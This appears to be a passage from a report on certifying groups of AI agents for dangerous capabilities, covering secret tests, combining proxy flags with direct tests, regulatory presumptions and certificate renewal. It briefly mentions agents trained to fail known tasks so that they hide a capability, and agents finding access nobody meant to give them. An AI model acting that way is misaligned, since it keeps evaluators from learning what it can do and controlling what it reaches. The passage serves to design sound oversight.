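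Secret measures are better suited to monitoring a market than to certification. A developer cannot design a group to meet a secret standard, and has little basis for an appeal after failing. The standard may not stay secret either. If a limit lies somewhere between 1 and 1,000 agents, a developer can find it in ten attempts by submitting groups of different sizes and halving the range each time.

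Certifiers could publish the capability that concerns them and the success rate they consider dangerous, but keep the test tasks and inspection times secret. Learner drivers similarly know which skills they need but not which route they will drive in the test. Charging for each application, or limiting how often a developer can reapply, would make it harder to find the test's limits by trial and error.

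Direct tests need this protection too, because a developer could train agents to fail at known tasks. Faking a useful capability is harder than hiding one. If a group of agents writes correct financial reports on companies the examiner chose that morning, it almost certainly has the capability.

### Combining a proxy with a direct test

Suppose 20 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and a proxy has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 18 of the dangerous systems and misses 2. It also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 safe systems, so only about one in six of the 116 flagged systems is dangerous.

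The example now adds a direct test that detects 60% of dangerous systems and never gives a false alarm. The table shows average results for four rules for deciding which systems to restrict.

| Restrict a system if | Direct tests needed | Dangerous systems caught | Dangerous systems missed | Safe systems restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy flags it | 0 | 18 | 2 | 98 |
| It succeeds in the direct test | 1,000 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
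| Both | 116 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Either | 884 | 19.2 | 0.8 | 98 |

Requiring both a proxy flag and proof from testing before restricting a system needs few tests and restricts no safe systems, but it misses nearly half the dangerous ones. Accepting either catches almost all of them but restricts 98 safe systems and needs far more tests. Testing flagged systems finds one dangerous system for every 11 tests, compared with one for about every 740 tests of unflagged systems.

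The figures assume that the direct test detects dangerous systems equally well whether or not the proxy flags them. If the two methods tend to miss the same systems, requiring both methods to flag a system could catch as many as 12, and accepting a flag from either could catch as few as 18.

Failing the direct test should reduce suspicion of a flagged system but not clear it. Of the about 105 flagged systems that fail, 7 are dangerous. This is roughly 7%, compared with 2% of all systems and 0.2% of those the proxy never flagged.

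Repeating the test may help, depending on why it failed. If the failures are due to chance, a second test would find 60% of the remaining 7, or about 4 more. If they are due to poor prompts, the same test will fail again, and the money would be better spent on a new team of testers.

The best rule depends on how serious the danger is. Restricting all 116 flagged systems, instead of only those that also succeed in the test, means restricting about 14 safe systems for each additional dangerous one caught. That is probably too many if the worst outcome is a shop's website going offline for an hour, but it is worth accepting if the group of agents could shut down hospitals.

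### Triggers and presumptions

The simplest way to combine the two is to use a proxy to decide which groups to test. Certifiers could impose temporary limits on a flagged group while they test it, then loosen them if the test finds nothing. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar automatic triggers for markets of agents. If agents suddenly do much better on benchmark tasks, start new agents unusually fast or take over a large share of the computing power, the triggers could isolate them and limit their resources. A proxy is enough for such measures because they are quick to reverse, but permanently banning a group should require stronger evidence.

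A regulator could also use a presumption that the developer may rebut, as the EU does for powerful models. It might presume that a group of agents is dangerous if they have a large running budget and access to outside systems. The developer would then have to provide evidence that the group is not dangerous.

Requiring the developer to show safety gives it a reason to test thoroughly, because the regulator can reject weak tests. Weak tests help the developer if the regulator has to prove danger instead. But a small company may be unable to afford 3,000 runs with expert testers, so regulators might need to provide shared test facilities.

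The kind of evidence also matters. Three hundred failed break-in attempts support a claim that the success rate is below 1% under the test conditions. The attack requires passwords and a network connection, so proof that the agents have neither supports a much stronger claim. Developers could therefore often rebut the presumption more easily by removing access than by running more tests. Removing access would usually make the group safer as well, although agents may find access that nobody meant to give them.

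### Limited certificates and renewal

Chan and colleagues argue that a certificate should contain only claims that evaluators can realistically establish, because otherwise it may create a false sense of security. The claim "This group cannot attack a hospital" is too broad. A defensible certificate would state that 20 named agents, with listed tools and a two-hour limit, failed in all 300 attempts to attack a particular test network. It would also describe who tried to draw out the capability and how much they spent.

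Anyone relying on the certificate must be able to check that it applies to the agents they are dealing with. Two agents can run on the same model but have different tools, instructions and memories. For a group, the check would also have to cover which agents can exchange messages.

Certifiers need oversight too. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them at all. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. An easy certificate is most valuable to a business that would fail a real inspection. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents can charge higher prices, which would reward careful developers. If the checks were weak, however, higher prices would also attract careless developers.

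A certificate for a stated configuration stops being valid when the configuration changes. Replacing one of 100 agents changes 5% of the possible groups of five, or about 3.8 million of 75 million. Evaluators do not have to repeat every test, but they should concentrate on groups that contain the new agent. A closure calculation can help choose among them. A new rule makes no immediate difference if some of its inputs are unavailable, but it may matter as soon as another agent supplies them, so evaluators should keep track of it.

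Certification should also be renewed when agents gain new links, because these can turn a pool of separate agents into a connected group. It may also need renewal simply because time has passed. Chan and colleagues note that claims about an agent's future behaviour can become outdated the longer it operates, and Tomašev and colleagues would recertify agents periodically as tests improve.

If a group's members change every few minutes, evaluators could not retest it after each change. A certificate could instead cover a range of groups, such as any 20 agents from an approved list that communicate only through a logged channel. Evaluators would test the combinations that look most dangerous, and the certificate would lapse if an unlisted agent joined.

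Removing an agent can also require renewing certification. In experiments by Patil and colleagues, agents could veto questions that would expose private information, so removing the most cautious agent from such a group might make it more dangerous. In Spera's framework, by contrast, any part of a safe group is also safe, so a smaller group would never need a new check.
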